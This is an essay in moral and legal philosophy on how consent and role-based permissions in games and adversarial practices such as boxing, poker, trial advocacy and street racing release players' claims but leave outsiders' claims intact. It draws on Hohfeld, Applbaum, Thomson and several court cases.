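# Why permissions inside games and adversarial practices cover participants but not outsiders

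## What games and adversarial practices permit, and whom they affect

An adversarial practice is a rule-governed activity in which participants are supposed to act against one another. Boxing, poker, litigation, elections and market competition are examples. In these practices people hit, mislead and ruin one another in ways that would ordinarily be wrong, and most observers think much of this is morally fine. Philosophers have offered several explanations: the people on the receiving end consented, the rules allow it, fairness among the players allows it, or the practice does enough good to make up for the harm. These explanations differ in whom they cover. For example, a boxer's consent may explain why his opponent is permitted to hit him, but it cannot justify injuring a passer-by.

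### Three cases

A poker player with a weak hand makes a large bet. An opponent with better cards takes the bet as a sign of strength, folds, and loses the pot. Outside the game, taking someone's money by deceiving them would be fraud or something close to it. But the opponent put the money down knowing that other players would try to do this. Albert Carr, who compared business to poker in an essay excerpted in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, thought cunning deception was vital to poker and no reason to think worse of the game.

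A bluff of this kind is a deception but probably not a lie. On the traditional definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), lying is making a statement to another person that the speaker believes is false and intends that person to believe. An unmarried man who wears a wedding ring does not lie, even if he hopes people will think he is married, because he makes no statement. The same reasoning seems to apply to a bet.

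Some limits on what players may do to one another are not written in any rulebook. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Honour among thieves* recounts a hand of Texas hold'em between two players nicknamed Mountain Mike and The-G. Mike held four twos, an extremely strong hand. The-G held next to nothing but bet everything, and Mike called, which ended the betting. Before either man had shown his cards, The-G shouted that he had four aces. Mike threw his hand away face down, forfeiting the pot, and only then saw The-G's cards. Under the casino's official rule, the hand was still live when The-G shouted, because a hand ends only when a player folds or both players' cards are face up. The essay nonetheless treats the shout as a wrong, because players share an understanding that deception stops once someone has called the last bet. The-G's bet was also meant to make Mike fold, but it was permitted because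 it came before the call.

In the second case a boxer punches an opponent in the head. That would be assault in the street, and the victim's injuries could last for life. In the ring the victim is another boxer trying to do the same. The usual explanation is consent. As the philosopher Burnham (2006) told a reader who had asked about rough play in football, a person who agrees to take part agrees to be on the receiving end. The Philosophers' Magazine essay points out that the agreement has limits here too, since it covers punches during rounds but not between them, or before or after the fight.

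A third, less comfortable case is the criminal trial, where defence counsel may question a prosecution witness they know is truthful and try to make the jury doubt her. Justice Byron White, dissenting in part from the U.S. Supreme Court's 1967 decision in *United States v. Wade*, wrote that counsel will normally confuse a truthful witness, or make the witness look unsure, if they can. A footnote to the dissent quotes Jerome Frank's *Courts on Trial*, which describes how a lawyer plays on an honest but timid witness's fear of the courtroom until she seems to be hiding something.

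Myers and Ohlbaum (2000), in *Discrediting the Truthful Witness*, wrote out such an examination for their law students. In it, prosecutors have charged Daniel Avery with raping Mary Beth Faulkner, and Avery has privately admitted it to his lawyer. The lawyer asks Faulkner about the five to seven drinks and two or three joints she had that evening, the darkened room, her tears, and the attacker's order to close her eyes. She could tell the police only that he was a white man between 5'9" and 5'11". Her answers are true, but the lawyer uses them to suggest to the jury that she may have the wrong man, despite knowing that she doesn't.

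Anyone who did this to a rape victim in ordinary life, knowing that she was telling the truth, would wrong her seriously. In court, the deception is aimed at the jurors, but it also affects Faulkner, who has to go through the attack again in public and may watch her attacker walk free. Neither the jurors nor Faulkner are in the position of a boxer who has agreed to fight, because courts summon jurors and can compel witnesses. Faulkner is also not a party to the case, which is between Avery and the state. Among the defenders of the practice whom Myers and Ohlbaum cite, Monroe Freedman argues that holding back would penalise the defendant for confiding in his lawyer, and John Mitchell argues that vigorous defence helps to check the power of the state. Both reasons may be good, but neither is based on anything Faulkner agreed to.

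### Claims, waivers and permissions

The vocabulary for describing these cases comes largely from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918), whose scheme the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) lays out. A person A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty *to A* to do it. It is important whom the duty is owed to. When a person has a claim not to be hit, everyone else owes that person in particular a duty not to hit them. A has a permission, which Hohfeld called a privilege, to do something if and only if A has no duty not to do it. The holder of a claim waives it by releasing someone from the matching duty. A householder who invites a neighbour in waives the claim that the neighbour stay out, and the neighbour then has permission to enter.

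Other people ordinarily cannot waive a claim on its holder's behalf. Hohfeld called this protection an immunity. For example, a stranger may not lend out a computer on its owner's behalf. An act that affects several people may therefore need a waiver from each of them, since it wrongs anyone who still holds a claim against it. If a boxer's punch misses the opponent and hits the referee, the opponent's waiver does not affect the referee's claim.

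A permission also differs from an excuse. A man who hits a stranger while delirious with fever has an excuse. The stranger had a claim not to be hit, and the blow was wrong, but the man is not to blame for it. Boxers and advocates, by contrast, maintain that they did nothing wrong.

Finally, harming someone is different from wronging them. To harm a person is to set back their interests, while to wrong a person is to violate a claim they hold. A baker who opens a better shop across the road may harm the old baker without wronging him. A trespasser who walks through an empty house and leaves no trace wrongs the owner but harms nobody. Tahzib's *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle* quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, who uses "harm" more broadly and counts it as a harm to deny someone what is due to him, even if he ends up no worse off than before. On that usage, many more wrongs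 are harms. The narrower usage suits games better, because games are full of losses that wrong nobody. Consent doesn't make a knockout hurt less, but it means the person knocked out has no complaint.

### The problem of permissible violation

A boxer's permission comes from the opponent's waiver, but lawyers, officials and executives often claim permission from their role. In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Applbaum (2000) asks how holding a professional or public position could permit acts that morality ordinarily forbids, such as violence, deception and coercion. Applbaum calls this the problem of permissible violation. The related problem of restricted reasons is why partisans, when deliberating, may ignore considerations that would matter to anyone else, as when a defence lawyer disregards the danger of setting a violent client free.

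In the imaginary country of Badland, everyone pursues their own advantage without scruple. Avarice talks Bully into buying a worthless painting, Bully dumps toxic waste near Cutthroat's backyard, and Cutthroat refuses to repay a loan from Avarice. In neighbouring Roland, also imaginary, people have the same motives, but each person hands their affairs to a trustee and acts as trustee for someone else. The same worthless painting is sold, one trustee lobbies for a law that lets a client dispose of poisons at a neighbour's risk, and another uses the legal system to free a client from a debt. The people of Roland do as much damage as those of Badland, but they pride themselves on their virtue because each of them is faithfully serving a client.

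A trustee cannot defend this by pointing to a promise, since a contract killer has made a promise too. Another defence is redescription, the argument that the practice changes what the act is, so that misleading a jury is zealous advocacy rather than deception. Applbaum replies that the old description remains true. The advocate is both advocating and deceiving, and people may judge the act under either description. The professions are also easier to defend in Roland than in most real places, because everybody there has a trustee. A family living downwind of a real waste dump may have no lobbyist.

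Applbaum then arranges the standard defences of adversaries in pairs. The running example is a campaign strategist who distorts an opponent's record to smear her in the eyes of voters.

| Claim that may hold but justifies little | Claim that would justify much but does not hold |
|---|---|
| Expectation: opponents expect slander and voters expect deception | Consent: opponents and voters consent to it |
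| Rules of the game: the rules of politics permit it | Fair play: fairness to the other players morally permits it |
| Increased net benefit: it does more good than harm | Pareto superiority: on balance it burdens nobody and benefits some |
| No difference: if this strategist refuses, someone else will do it | Self-defeat: if this strategist refuses, someone else will do it more viciously |

Two further pairs concern the strategist's duties to the job and don't address the victims. One pair is "the role requires this" and "morality requires obedience to the role". The other is setting aside one's self-interest and setting aside one's moral judgment. Applbaum concludes that people easily confuse the two ideas in each of the six pairs, but that the second never follows from the first.

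Expecting something is not the same as permitting it. Residents of a street with many burglaries expect burglars, but they have not waived any rights. The rules of a practice, on Applbaum's view, have no necessary moral content. Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, served Louis XVI and then the Revolution, and put to death each defeated faction in turn with the same professional detachment. Showing that he followed the rules of his office would not settle whether he acted rightly. Fair play is a stronger defence because it appeals to what people owe one another when they share the benefits and burdens of a scheme. Applbaum thinks it the most promising defence of at least some violent, coercive or deceptive practices.

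The two tests in the third pair can give different results. Suppose a tactic gives a hundred people a gain of 2 each and one person a loss of 50. It passes the first test because the net benefit is 150, but it fails the second because one person is worse off on balance. A pickpocket illustrates the last pair. He cannot defend himself by showing that a rival was about to take the same wallet, but if the victim would also have been beaten had he held back, he has at least some defense to offer her.

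Each claim on the right of the table is a justification to the injured person herself, such as that she agreed, shares in the benefits, or avoided a worse fate. This reflects Applbaum's contractualism, the view that an act is justified only if each person it burdens could reasonably accept the reasons for it. Applbaum accepts that a violation could pass this test if forbidding it would be self-defeating, or would leave some people worse off and nobody better off, but thinks that the adversary professions seldom meet these conditions.

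The verdict is more convincing for campaign strategists than for games. Boxers and poker players usually do consent, so the stronger member of the first pair holds for them. The verdict also depends on the contractualist premise, as Applbaum admits. If utilitarianism is correct, there is no deep moral objection to an adversary profession whose benefits at least match its burdens, and only the increased net benefit row matters. Some legal ethicists resist this framing. According to a history of the field reviewed in Jotwell, the first generation of legal ethicists tended to agree with Applbaum that lawyers must justify their conduct in ordinary moral terms. The second treated the lawyer's role as a question for political philosophy, about how people with reasonable but conflicting moral views can live under common institutions. That approach may make a better case for having advocates, but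 it does not by itself explain why Faulkner should bear the burden.

### Who joined, and how far

A willing player enters knowingly and freely and can leave, but it is sometimes unclear who qualifies. The Philosophers' Magazine essay describes Tex, a rich man who sits down at the table and announces that he will get drunk and play until somebody has lost everything. Many poker players see no problem, since Tex chose to drink. The essay argues that voluntary drunkenness makes Tex responsible for what he does to others but does not permit others to exploit him. If that is right, a person can begin the evening as a willing player and stop being one by getting drunk.

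A spectator has chosen to be near the game but not to play it. Someone who buys a seat close to the pitch has accepted some risk, perhaps that of being hit by a stray ball, but hardly the way players treat one another.

Some participants, such as conscripts, defendants and subpoenaed witnesses, are targets of a practice's moves even though they did not choose to enter it and cannot leave. Writers who treat a whole field as a game tend to overlook them. The U.S. Naval Academy's *The Justification for Harm and Intelligence Ethics* discusses an argument by Tony Pfaff and Jeffrey Tiel that intelligence officers, and perhaps heads of state and soldiers, are part of the game of espionage and so may be deceived and blackmailed, much as a football player may be tackled. The comparison has some force for a career spy but is weaker for a conscript, who was forced to take part.

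Games can also harm a player's dependants. If a boxer can no longer work, his daughter loses his support, and a gambler's husband may lose the rent money. Because the harm reaches them through the player, it is hard to say whether they have a complaint against the opponent, the player, or no one. A passer-by has no such connection to a player. A golf ball that clears the fence hits whoever happens to be there, and Bully's waste would poison any neighbour as readily as it poisons Cutthroat. Economists call a cost that falls on someone who is not party to the transaction an externality.

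The last class consists of people whose own lives or property are the stake. When two gamblers bet a third man's house, or two parents fight in court over a child, the contest decides what happens to the house or the child. The harm to the third party is therefore part of the outcome rather than a side effect, and the players can lose only through that outcome. Such a person may have had less say in being involved than the passer-by, who could have taken another road.

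Genuine consent covers a willing player. It is much less clear what covers a spectator, a witness or a boxer's daughter, and whether anything covers a passer-by or a man whose house others have put at stake. The passer-by and the homeowner did not agree to the game's rules, and the duty of fair play binds only people who willingly accept a share of the benefits. A practice may benefit everyone, but it is unclear whether that is a reason these outsiders would have to accept or only one that suits the players.

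## How entering a game gives up a claim, and why only the player's own

When two boxers agree to fight, each releases the other from a duty not to hit him. In Hohfeld's scheme, each exercises a power, the ability to change what people owe one another. Hohfeld's table of legal relations, in *Hohfeld on Rights*, pairs each power with a liability in the person whose position it can change, and each immunity with a disability, which is the lack of such a power. A boxer has the power to lift his opponent's duty towards him, but the promoter, the crowd and the opponent do not.

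The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd called the effect of consent "moral magic". Simons, in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, quotes her examples, including that consent turns a trespass into a dinner party and a battery into a handshake. Simons cites them alongside the legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, which means roughly that a willing person suffers no wrong.

*Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action* (Healey, 2018) argues that X's consent gives Y a directed permission, which means that Y would not wrong X by doing what X has consented to. This is a narrower effect than Hurd's examples suggest, since in them consent seems to turn wrong acts into right ones. Suppose two surgeons, Steve and Sally, agree to have sex when both should be in the operating theatre saving Zack's life. Neither wrongs the other, but both seriously wrong Zack. Whether an act is right overall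 also depends on what Y owes to other people, and on duties that Y owes to nobody in particular, such as a duty not to burn a great painting even if its owner agrees.

In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) holds that if Y consents to X's doing something, X gains a privilege of doing it only "as regards Y". Suppose a woman tells a friend that, for her part, he is free to assassinate the President. Thomson thinks it plausible that the woman gives him a privilege, but only as regards herself, so the President's claim not to be killed is as strong as before.

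### What counts as giving consent

Philosophers disagree about what a person has to do to release a claim. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, hold that consent is an attitude, which a person can have without expressing it. Their opponent, Tom Dougherty, thinks that consent has to be communicated to the other party, as a promise does. Thomson leans towards requiring that the other party also accept it. If a woman tells a man that he may stroke her knee and he rudely declines, she could perhaps still object if he later changes his mind and strokes it.

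Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, describes a father watching on a security camera as his estranged son takes money from his car. The father does not want his son to become a thief, so he silently consents. Renzo thinks the consent works, so the son does not commit the particular wrong of taking the money without consent, though he still shows disrespect by not asking. Renzo calls such consent defective because it can leave the other person with a duty to apologise or explain.

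Whether consent must be communicated rarely matters for professional boxers, since they sign a contract and climb into the ring, but it could matter in a gym. Suppose a man has agreed to light sparring but has privately decided that his partner may hit him at full force. If the partner, unaware of this, throws a full-force punch, Alexander and colleagues, who treat consent as an attitude, would have to say that it broke no claim, while Dougherty, who thinks consent must be communicated, would have to say that it did. On either view, the consent has to come from the man who takes the punch.

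### Competence, information and freedom

Consent releases a claim only under certain conditions. Kershnar and Kelly (2019), in *Rights and consent in mixed martial arts*, give the usual ones: the person must be competent, act voluntarily, and know enough about what they are agreeing to.

Whether someone is competent to consent depends on the decision. *The Scope of Consent* gives the example of a woman with dementia who can decide whether to let a neighbour into her house but not whether to have major surgery. Competence can also change during a fight. A boxer who was able to agree to twelve rounds beforehand may, after a heavy knockdown in the fourth, no longer be able to decide whether to go on. Age also complicates consent. Combat Sports Law's *Is Sport Structured Brain Trauma Child Abuse?* asks how old someone must be to consent to brain trauma, and reports a paper arguing that full-contact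 sport for children amounts to abuse.

The information condition cannot require full knowledge, because nobody has it. A patient who lets a clinician take her blood has permitted it even if she doesn't know that the syringe was made in Scotland. Regret doesn't undo consent either. But some facts do matter. According to an article on a BMJ blog, the effects of repeated head impacts in contact sport, including dementia, may appear only years after an athlete has taken part. A boxer who knows that he may be knocked out, but has never heard of these effects, understands what he is agreeing to much less well than he may think.

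Deception can also undermine consent when it misleads a player about what game he is playing or on what terms. *Good Violence, Bad Violence* (Nguyen and Zagal, 2016) describes a strong chess player who lowers his online ranking so that he can crush beginners. His opponents agreed to play someone at about their own level, and he has tricked them into a different game. A poker bluff deceives a player only about the cards, and he agreed to that kind of deception. A marked deck would be closer to the false ranking.

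Thomson proposes that consent given under coercion or through fraud still gives the other person a privilege, unless that person is at fault for the coercion or fraud. A robber gains no privilege from consent he extracts at gunpoint. But a boxer who fights because he is poor does give his opponent a privilege to hit him, provided the opponent did not make him poor. This seems right about most poor boxers, but the rule is less attractive in extreme cases. If a gangster forces a man into the ring by threatening his children, Thomson's rule implies that the man's consent is valid as long as his opponent knows nothing about the threat and had no part in it. It seems more natural to say that the opponent wrongs him but has an excellent excuse.

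### Scope and withdrawal

Even valid consent is narrow. *The Scope of Consent* describes a person who consents as keeping her rights but making an exception to them for some people and some acts. Someone who agrees to surgery on her ear has not agreed to surgery on her leg. Consent is also limited in time. If a woman tells a man he may kiss her, and he leaves the room and comes back twenty years later, he can hardly rely on what she said.

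Consent covers types of act, so a person can consent without foreseeing each act. Someone who lends out a car doesn't know which turns the driver will take, and a boxer permits jabs and hooks, within limits, without knowing where they will land.

An act can also fall within those limits and still wrong the person who consented. Healey imagines a patient who tells a surgeon that she may perform either of two procedures. If she chooses the one she believes is much worse for him, she wrongs him despite his consent, because she also owes him a duty of care. Fighters may have a similar duty. Kershnar and Kelly mention that Mark Hunt, a mixed martial artist, stops hitting opponents once they are unconscious, before the referee signals the end. If a fighter has a duty to stop then, this may be because the opponent's consent ends when he can no longer defend himself, or because the fighter owes him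 a separate duty of care.

A boxer can withdraw his permission to be hit by retiring between rounds, though this may breach his contract. Thomson points out that giving permission often combines two acts. A person who says "feel free to eat my salad" gives a privilege and typically also promises not to interfere. A boxer who signs for a fight likewise waives a claim and makes a promise. If he quits after two rounds, he may owe the promoter money, but his opponent may no longer hit him. A poker player can also leave the table, but he can't take back chips he has already bet, because placing the bet committed them to the pot.

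### Four blows and two bluffs

Suppose two boxers, Red and Blue, are fighting under ordinary rules, and Red breaks Blue's jaw with a clean hook. Blue had a claim not to be hit, but he gave it up when he freely entered the fight knowing the risks. So although the injury is severe, Blue has no complaint against Red.

Red's next punch lands a second after the bell. Strictly, Blue consented only to punches during the rounds. But boxers know that a fighter in the middle of a combination may not stop in time, so Blue has plausibly accepted some late punches too. English criminal law now makes a similar allowance. Pendlebury, in *Perceptions of Playing Culture in Sport*, credits *R v Barnes*, a case about a football tackle, with first recognising that players can sometimes consent to contact outside the rules. This allowance would not cover Red's punch if he had waited for Blue to drop his hands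 and turn towards his corner.

Then Red bites Blue's ear, as Mike Tyson bit Evander Holyfield's in 1997. Unlike the hook, the bite wrongs Blue, even though it may do far less damage. Blue agreed to punches, not to every kind of injury up to a certain severity. He could have agreed to a contest that allowed biting, but he did not.

Finally, suppose Blue ducks and Red's fist goes through the ropes and hits a photographer. Blue's consent doesn't matter here, because the claim not to be hit belongs to the photographer. The photographer may have accepted some risk by sitting so close, perhaps that of a fighter falling on him, but the boxers' agreement did not accept it for him. Red may have an excuse, since he was aiming at Blue. But if the two had agreed beforehand to hit the photographer, their agreement would not have given either of them permission to do it. A punch that lands on Blue can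 also affect an outsider. In a footnote, Healey imagines a punch that gets blood on a third person's shirt. Blue can permit the punch, but not the damage to someone else's clothes.

The same reasoning applies to a bluff. Ann bets heavily on a weak hand, and Ben folds and loses the £500 he has put in the pot. If the money was his, he has no complaint. By sitting down to play, he released Ann from any duty not to mislead him about her cards and agreed to hand over his stake if he lost the hand. Weimer (2016), in *Autonomous Authorization of Deception in Sport*, argues that deception in sport is acceptable ultimately because participants have made this kind of agreement, not because the deception exercises the sport's skills.

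Now suppose that Ben took the £500 from Carla's till. He still cannot complain that Ann's bluff deceived him, but he had no power to give her the money. *The Scope of Consent* describes a joint owner who lets someone use an item without knowing that the other owner has sold it. Her consent is "normatively inert" because she no longer has the right she is trying to waive. Ben never had a right to the £500, so Carla keeps her claim to it however well Ann played. If Ann did not know where the money came from, she has an excuse for taking it, but not for keeping it once she finds out.

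The law on stolen cash is more complicated, because courts often protect people who receive it in good faith and give something of value in return, so that people can safely accept banknotes. Gambling winnings have not always had this protection. In *Lipkin Gorman v Karpnale* (1991), the House of Lords ordered a London casino to repay about £150,000 to a firm of solicitors after one of its partners gambled there with money from the firm's client account. The casino had acted in good faith, but gambling contracts were void at the time, so in law it had given nothing of value for the money. When a court does let an innocent winner keep stolen cash, it relies on a rule about currency, not on the thief's consent.

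### Why more players make no difference

These cases all follow from the rule that consent releases a claim only when it comes from someone with power over that claim, ordinarily its holder. An agreement between players therefore does not change any outsider's claims.

Adding players to a game does not let them waive an outsider's claims. Each player can waive only their own claims, so even if all of them waive everything they can, the outsider's claims remain. Two boxers cannot give each other permission to hit a photographer, and neither could a larger group of boxers.

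The rule that people can waive only their own claims has some exceptions. Parents can consent to medical treatment for their own young child, though not for other people's children. An owner can also give someone else the power to waive her claims. If she tells a friend to dispose of her salad as he likes, he can give it to a third person, who then takes it on the owner's authority. Neither exception applies to Red and Blue, because they are not the photographer's guardians and he has not appointed them to act for him.

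People can also lose claims without waiving them. The U.S. Naval Academy article on intelligence ethics gives the example of an unprovoked attacker, who forfeits his right not to be harmed in self-defence, but the photographer has attacked nobody. Thomson argues that governments can take rights away too, but only if the government is legitimate and acts permissibly in doing so. Even if a majority found it offensive for black and white people to hold hands in public and had the legislature forbid it, Thomson thinks the couples would still be morally at liberty to do so. If a majority with a legislature behind it cannot remove a moral liberty, it is hard to see how a group of players could do so by agreeing among themselves.

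### The same rule in contracts and treaties

Contract law has a similar rule, called privity of contract. In English law, two people cannot make a contract that imposes a duty on a third. Traditionally, they could not give the third person an enforceable right either. In *Tweddle v Atkinson* (1861), the fathers of a bride and groom had promised each other to pay the groom money. The bride's father died without paying, and the court held that the groom could not sue the estate because he was not a party to the agreement. Parliament relaxed the rule on rights in the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, which lets outsiders enforce some benefits that a contract gives them but does not let the parties impose duties on them.

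States follow a similar rule. Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) provides that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. Drafters in both fields made it easier to benefit an outsider than to burden one. Under the Convention's next two articles, a third state must expressly accept an obligation in writing, but it is presumed to agree to a right unless there is some sign that it does not.

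The parallel is imperfect because contracts and treaties mostly create duties, whereas a waiver removes them. Thomson's account makes the connection closer by treating promising and consenting as counterparts. A person who promises not to do something gives up a privilege of doing it, and a person who consents gives up a claim. In each case the person loses a right, and an agreement between other people is not enough to cause that loss.

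An agreement can still harm outsiders without wronging them, as the new bakery harmed the old one. A supply contract between two firms can ruin a third by taking its best customer. Privity does not prevent such harm, but it means the two firms cannot remove any of the third firm's existing rights by agreement.

### Whether consent is enough between players

So far the argument has assumed that fighters can waive their claims against being injured. English criminal courts have been reluctant to accept this. In *R v Coney* (1882), a prosecution of spectators at a prize fight, eleven judges held that the fight was illegal and that the fighters' consent was irrelevant. Their reasons differed, as legalblog.ie's summary of five of the judges shows. Mr Justice Cave distinguished blows struck in anger from blows struck in sport, and Mr Justice Mathew stressed the danger. The other three relied at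 least partly on injury to the public or the risk of a breach of the peace.

In *R v Brown* (1993) the House of Lords, by three votes to two, upheld the convictions of men who had injured one another in consensual sadomasochistic sessions. *A Different Ball Game* describes it as the leading case behind much of the discussion of consent in sport. *R v Barnes* (2004) concerned an amateur footballer who, as 5RB's *R v Barnes* recounts, had seriously injured an opponent's leg with a sliding tackle. Lord Woolf, in the judgment summarised in *Regina v Barnes*, said that people generally cannot consent in law to bodily harm, but that contact sports are an exception. For these, a court should ask whether the incident went beyond the risks a player could reasonably be expected to have accepted. The Court of Appeal allowed the footballer's appeal because, according to LawProf's *R v Barnes [2004] EWCA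 Crim 3246, [2005] Crim LR 381*, the trial judge had not told the jury how to identify what players consent to.

A state may have reason to punish a fight that wrongs neither fighter, for example because it starts a riot, so these cases do not show that a boxer keeps his moral claim against his opponent. The philosopher Nicholas Dixon objects more directly in a 2015 critique of mixed martial arts, in which fighters may punch, kick and choke one another. He argues that each fighter treats the other as an object to be injured, and so violates Kant's principle that people must never treat anyone merely as a means. Dixon gives several reasons why consent does not solve this. Poverty may coerce some fighters into taking part. The right to dignified treatment may be one that nobody can waive. And even if a fighter waives his rights, the treatment may still degrade him, as Dixon thinks dwarf-tossing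 degrades a willing participant.

Kershnar and Kelly reply that if rights protect a person's control over his own life, that control should include the ability to give up rights. They compare a person to an author, who would have less creative control if others limited what could happen to a character, even for the author's benefit. As for degradation, they doubt that anyone has a right against another person's attitudes. Someone with a mind-reading machine would not be entitled to demand an apology for the thoughts she found. They add that many fighters respect their opponents anyway.

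The reply about attitudes is persuasive, but the one about inalienable rights is less so. Kershnar and Kelly accept that on their view a person can permissibly give up autonomy altogether. This seems to allow people to sell themselves into slavery, which many readers will take as a reason to reject the premise. They also argue that even if some rights are inalienable, being punched does not usually destroy the abilities those rights depend on, such as the ability to reason. This defends boxing less well than most sports, because repeated blows to the head can cause dementia. They answer that driving and flying occasionally destroy those abilities too, but boxers, unlike drivers, try to knock each other out.

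Dixon also has trouble explaining why fighting differs from sports he accepts. *A critical note on a purported disanalogy* points out that Dixon defends tactics in which cyclists exploit their rivals' pain, and argues that the same defence covers mixed martial arts. Browning and Veit (2021), in *Ethics of mixed martial arts*, call the sport praiseworthy because it develops moral character.

In *Consent and Right Action in Sport* (2012), Steven Weimer treats consent as central, though not the only thing that matters, and argues that participants' consent takes priority when it conflicts with considerations about a sport's purpose. In a later reply to Dixon, Weimer reconstructs the principle behind Dixon's view of when people may deliberately hurt one another. According to Kershnar and Kelly, the reconstructed principle is that hurting someone can be permissible if the recipient consents and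 wants the treatment either for its own sake or as a means to something else. In the second case, the person inflicting it must also be partly motivated to help. Kershnar and Kelly object that a person who owns a claim can waive it for any reason, regardless of the other party's motives. This seems right if the question is only whether the waiver works, since an opponent who fights purely for the prize money does not thereby commit an assault.

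Nguyen and Zagal ask instead how competition can be good for the person who loses. They count any attempt to frustrate another person's will as a kind of violence, including taking a chess opponent's pieces. To explain how this violence can be transformed into something good, they use Bernard Suits's account of games, in which players adopt a goal for the sake of the struggle to reach it. A marathon runner, for example, has no independent wish to be at the finish line. If the struggle is what a player really wants, an opponent who blocks her is helping her get it.

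Nguyen and Zagal argue that an ethical competitor needs both consent and a suitable match. They imagine an expert who agrees to play chess with his nephew because he will enjoy humiliating him. The boy is eager to play, but he is too weak a player to realise that he has no chance. Both consented, but the uncle knew that the game would give the boy no worthwhile struggle. One can accept their requirement and still think that the uncle violated no claim, if the boy understood enough to waive it. The uncle was unkind even if the boy waived his claim.

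Their account fits chess better than boxing. They distinguish "mere violence", which frustrates only a player's plans within the game, from "significant violence", which attacks resources, such as the body, that people need for everything else they do. A boxer may get the struggle he wanted and still be unable to work ten years later. The account also does not extend to the photographer, because he has not adopted the goal of winning the fight, so Red's punch cannot be an obstacle in a struggle that he chose.

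## How courts treat players and outsiders hurt by the same game

Boxing matches seldom injure bystanders, but car races and cricket matches can more easily do so. Street races have killed both racers and people uninvolved in the race, sometimes in the same crash. Courts in these cases decide questions of crime and compensation, so their rulings are only indirect evidence of who has a moral complaint. But the judges' reasons often depend on whether the person killed had taken part.

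### A race in Hialeah

*Velazquez v. State* (1990), a Florida District Court of Appeal case, arose from a drag race between two strangers. Isaac Velazquez and Adalberto Alvarez met at a restaurant in Hialeah, Florida, early on 23 April 1988 and agreed to race. They marked out a quarter of a mile on a public road that ended at a guardrail with a canal behind it. They raced away from the canal and finished without trouble. Then Alvarez suddenly turned round and sped back towards the canal, and Velazquez followed.

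Alvarez reached an estimated 123 mph and Velazquez 98 mph. Both braked as they neared the end of the road, but neither could stop. Alvarez, about a car's length ahead, went through the guardrail, flew over the canal and hit the far bank. The impact threw him out, and the car landed on him and killed him. He had been drinking and wore no seat belt. Velazquez, who was sober, crashed into the canal and swam out unhurt.

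Prosecutors charged Velazquez with vehicular homicide, which in Florida meant killing someone by driving so recklessly that death or serious injury was likely. He pleaded no contest but kept his right to appeal, and the trial court gave him four years' probation. The appeal court had no doubt that he had driven recklessly and endangered everyone nearby. It also accepted that Alvarez would not have died without the race. But the offence also required "proximate cause", a connection between the driving and the death close enough to make it fair to hold the defendant responsible. The court found no such connection because nobody had forced Alvarez to race, to turn back or to drive at 123 mph. In its view, he had in effect killed himself, so it reversed Velazquez's conviction.

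The court also said that Velazquez would have been guilty if Alvarez had hit and killed an oncoming motorist who was lawfully using the road, because by racing Velazquez would have aided and abetted Alvarez's reckless driving. The judges relied on *Jacobs v. State* (1966), in which another Florida court upheld a racer's manslaughter conviction after a different driver in the race hit an outsider's car head-on and killed its driver. Velazquez's own driving could have been exactly the same in both cases. The difference was that the motorist, unlike Alvarez, would have had no responsibility for his own death.

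### When a racer dies

The Florida court took much of its reasoning from an Oregon case. In February 1973 Toby Petersen raced his pickup against Richard Wille's Chevrolet through a residential part of Portland. Petersen stopped at a junction, but Wille drove past him through a stop sign, and a truck hit the Chevrolet, killing Wille and his passenger, Daniel Warren. The state charged Petersen with the manslaughter of Warren, and the Court of Appeals of Oregon upheld his conviction in *State v. Petersen* (1974).

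Chief Judge Schwab dissented. He thought the real question was whether to hold Petersen responsible for the death, which was a matter of policy. People often do reckless things together, and as long as they all take part "knowingly and voluntarily", he saw no point in convicting the survivors when someone dies. Professional racing drivers knowingly risk death for a living, and most people would find it strange to prosecute the other drivers after a fatal accident on the track. Later that year, the Supreme Court of Oregon adopted his reasoning in *State v. Petersen* (1974), reversing the manslaughter conviction but leaving in place his conviction for leaving the scene.

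Schwab's principle covers more cases than the Florida court's. Alvarez was driving, so one can say that he killed himself, but Warren was only a passenger. If Petersen was not responsible for Warren's death, it must be because Warren willingly took part, which is close to saying that he accepted the risk. The Florida rule applies only when the dead driver's own recklessness killed him and the survivor did nothing more than take part in the race, so it would not protect a racer who rammed his rival.

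The majority in the Court of Appeals of Oregon answered the comparison with professional racing by saying that a race on a track poses little risk to the public, whereas Petersen and Wille had driven past houses, side streets, a school and a playground. They were equally reckless whoever died, and the majority thought it was chance that the victim was a participant's passenger. This is a good reason to punish street racing but a weaker one to hold Petersen responsible for Warren's death, because the danger to the public did not make Warren any less willing. Oregon had a separate law against racing on public roads, which applied no matter who died, or whether anyone did.

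In *Goldring v. State* (1995), the Court of Special Appeals of Maryland reached the opposite conclusion. James Goldring and Robert Hall had spent a day in April 1993 racing other drivers at a track, which closed before they could race each other. They moved to a country road twenty feet wide with a 45 mph speed limit, where they had a flagman and between 50 and 75 spectators. Both cars exceeded 100 mph. Hall's car veered into the side of Goldring's, left the road and hit two other vehicles. The crash killed Hall, a 13-year-old boy named James Young Jr. and a man named Antonio Carter. A jury convicted Goldring of manslaughter for all three deaths, and he was sentenced to a total of sixteen and a half years in prison.

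The appeal court upheld all three convictions. It was unwilling to say that Goldring's conduct had caused the onlookers' deaths but not Hall's. Its reasoning about causation is hard to fault, since the same loss of control killed all three. But a single crash can kill both someone who accepted the danger and someone who did not, and the court's reasoning does not address Schwab's question of whether a survivor should be held responsible for the death of a willing participant.

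The Maryland judges drew support from *Commonwealth v. Atencio* (1963), a Russian roulette case decided by the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts. After a day of drinking wine in a Boston rooming house, three men took turns with a revolver that held one cartridge. James Marshall put the gun to his head and pulled the trigger, then James Atencio did the same, and the gun did not fire either time. Stewart Britch went next and died. The court upheld the manslaughter convictions of both survivors. It reasoned that they may have had no duty to stop Britch from playing, but they had a duty not to join him, and the jury could find that by playing they had encouraged him. The court distinguished this from drag racing, in which much depends on the skill of the driver who dies.

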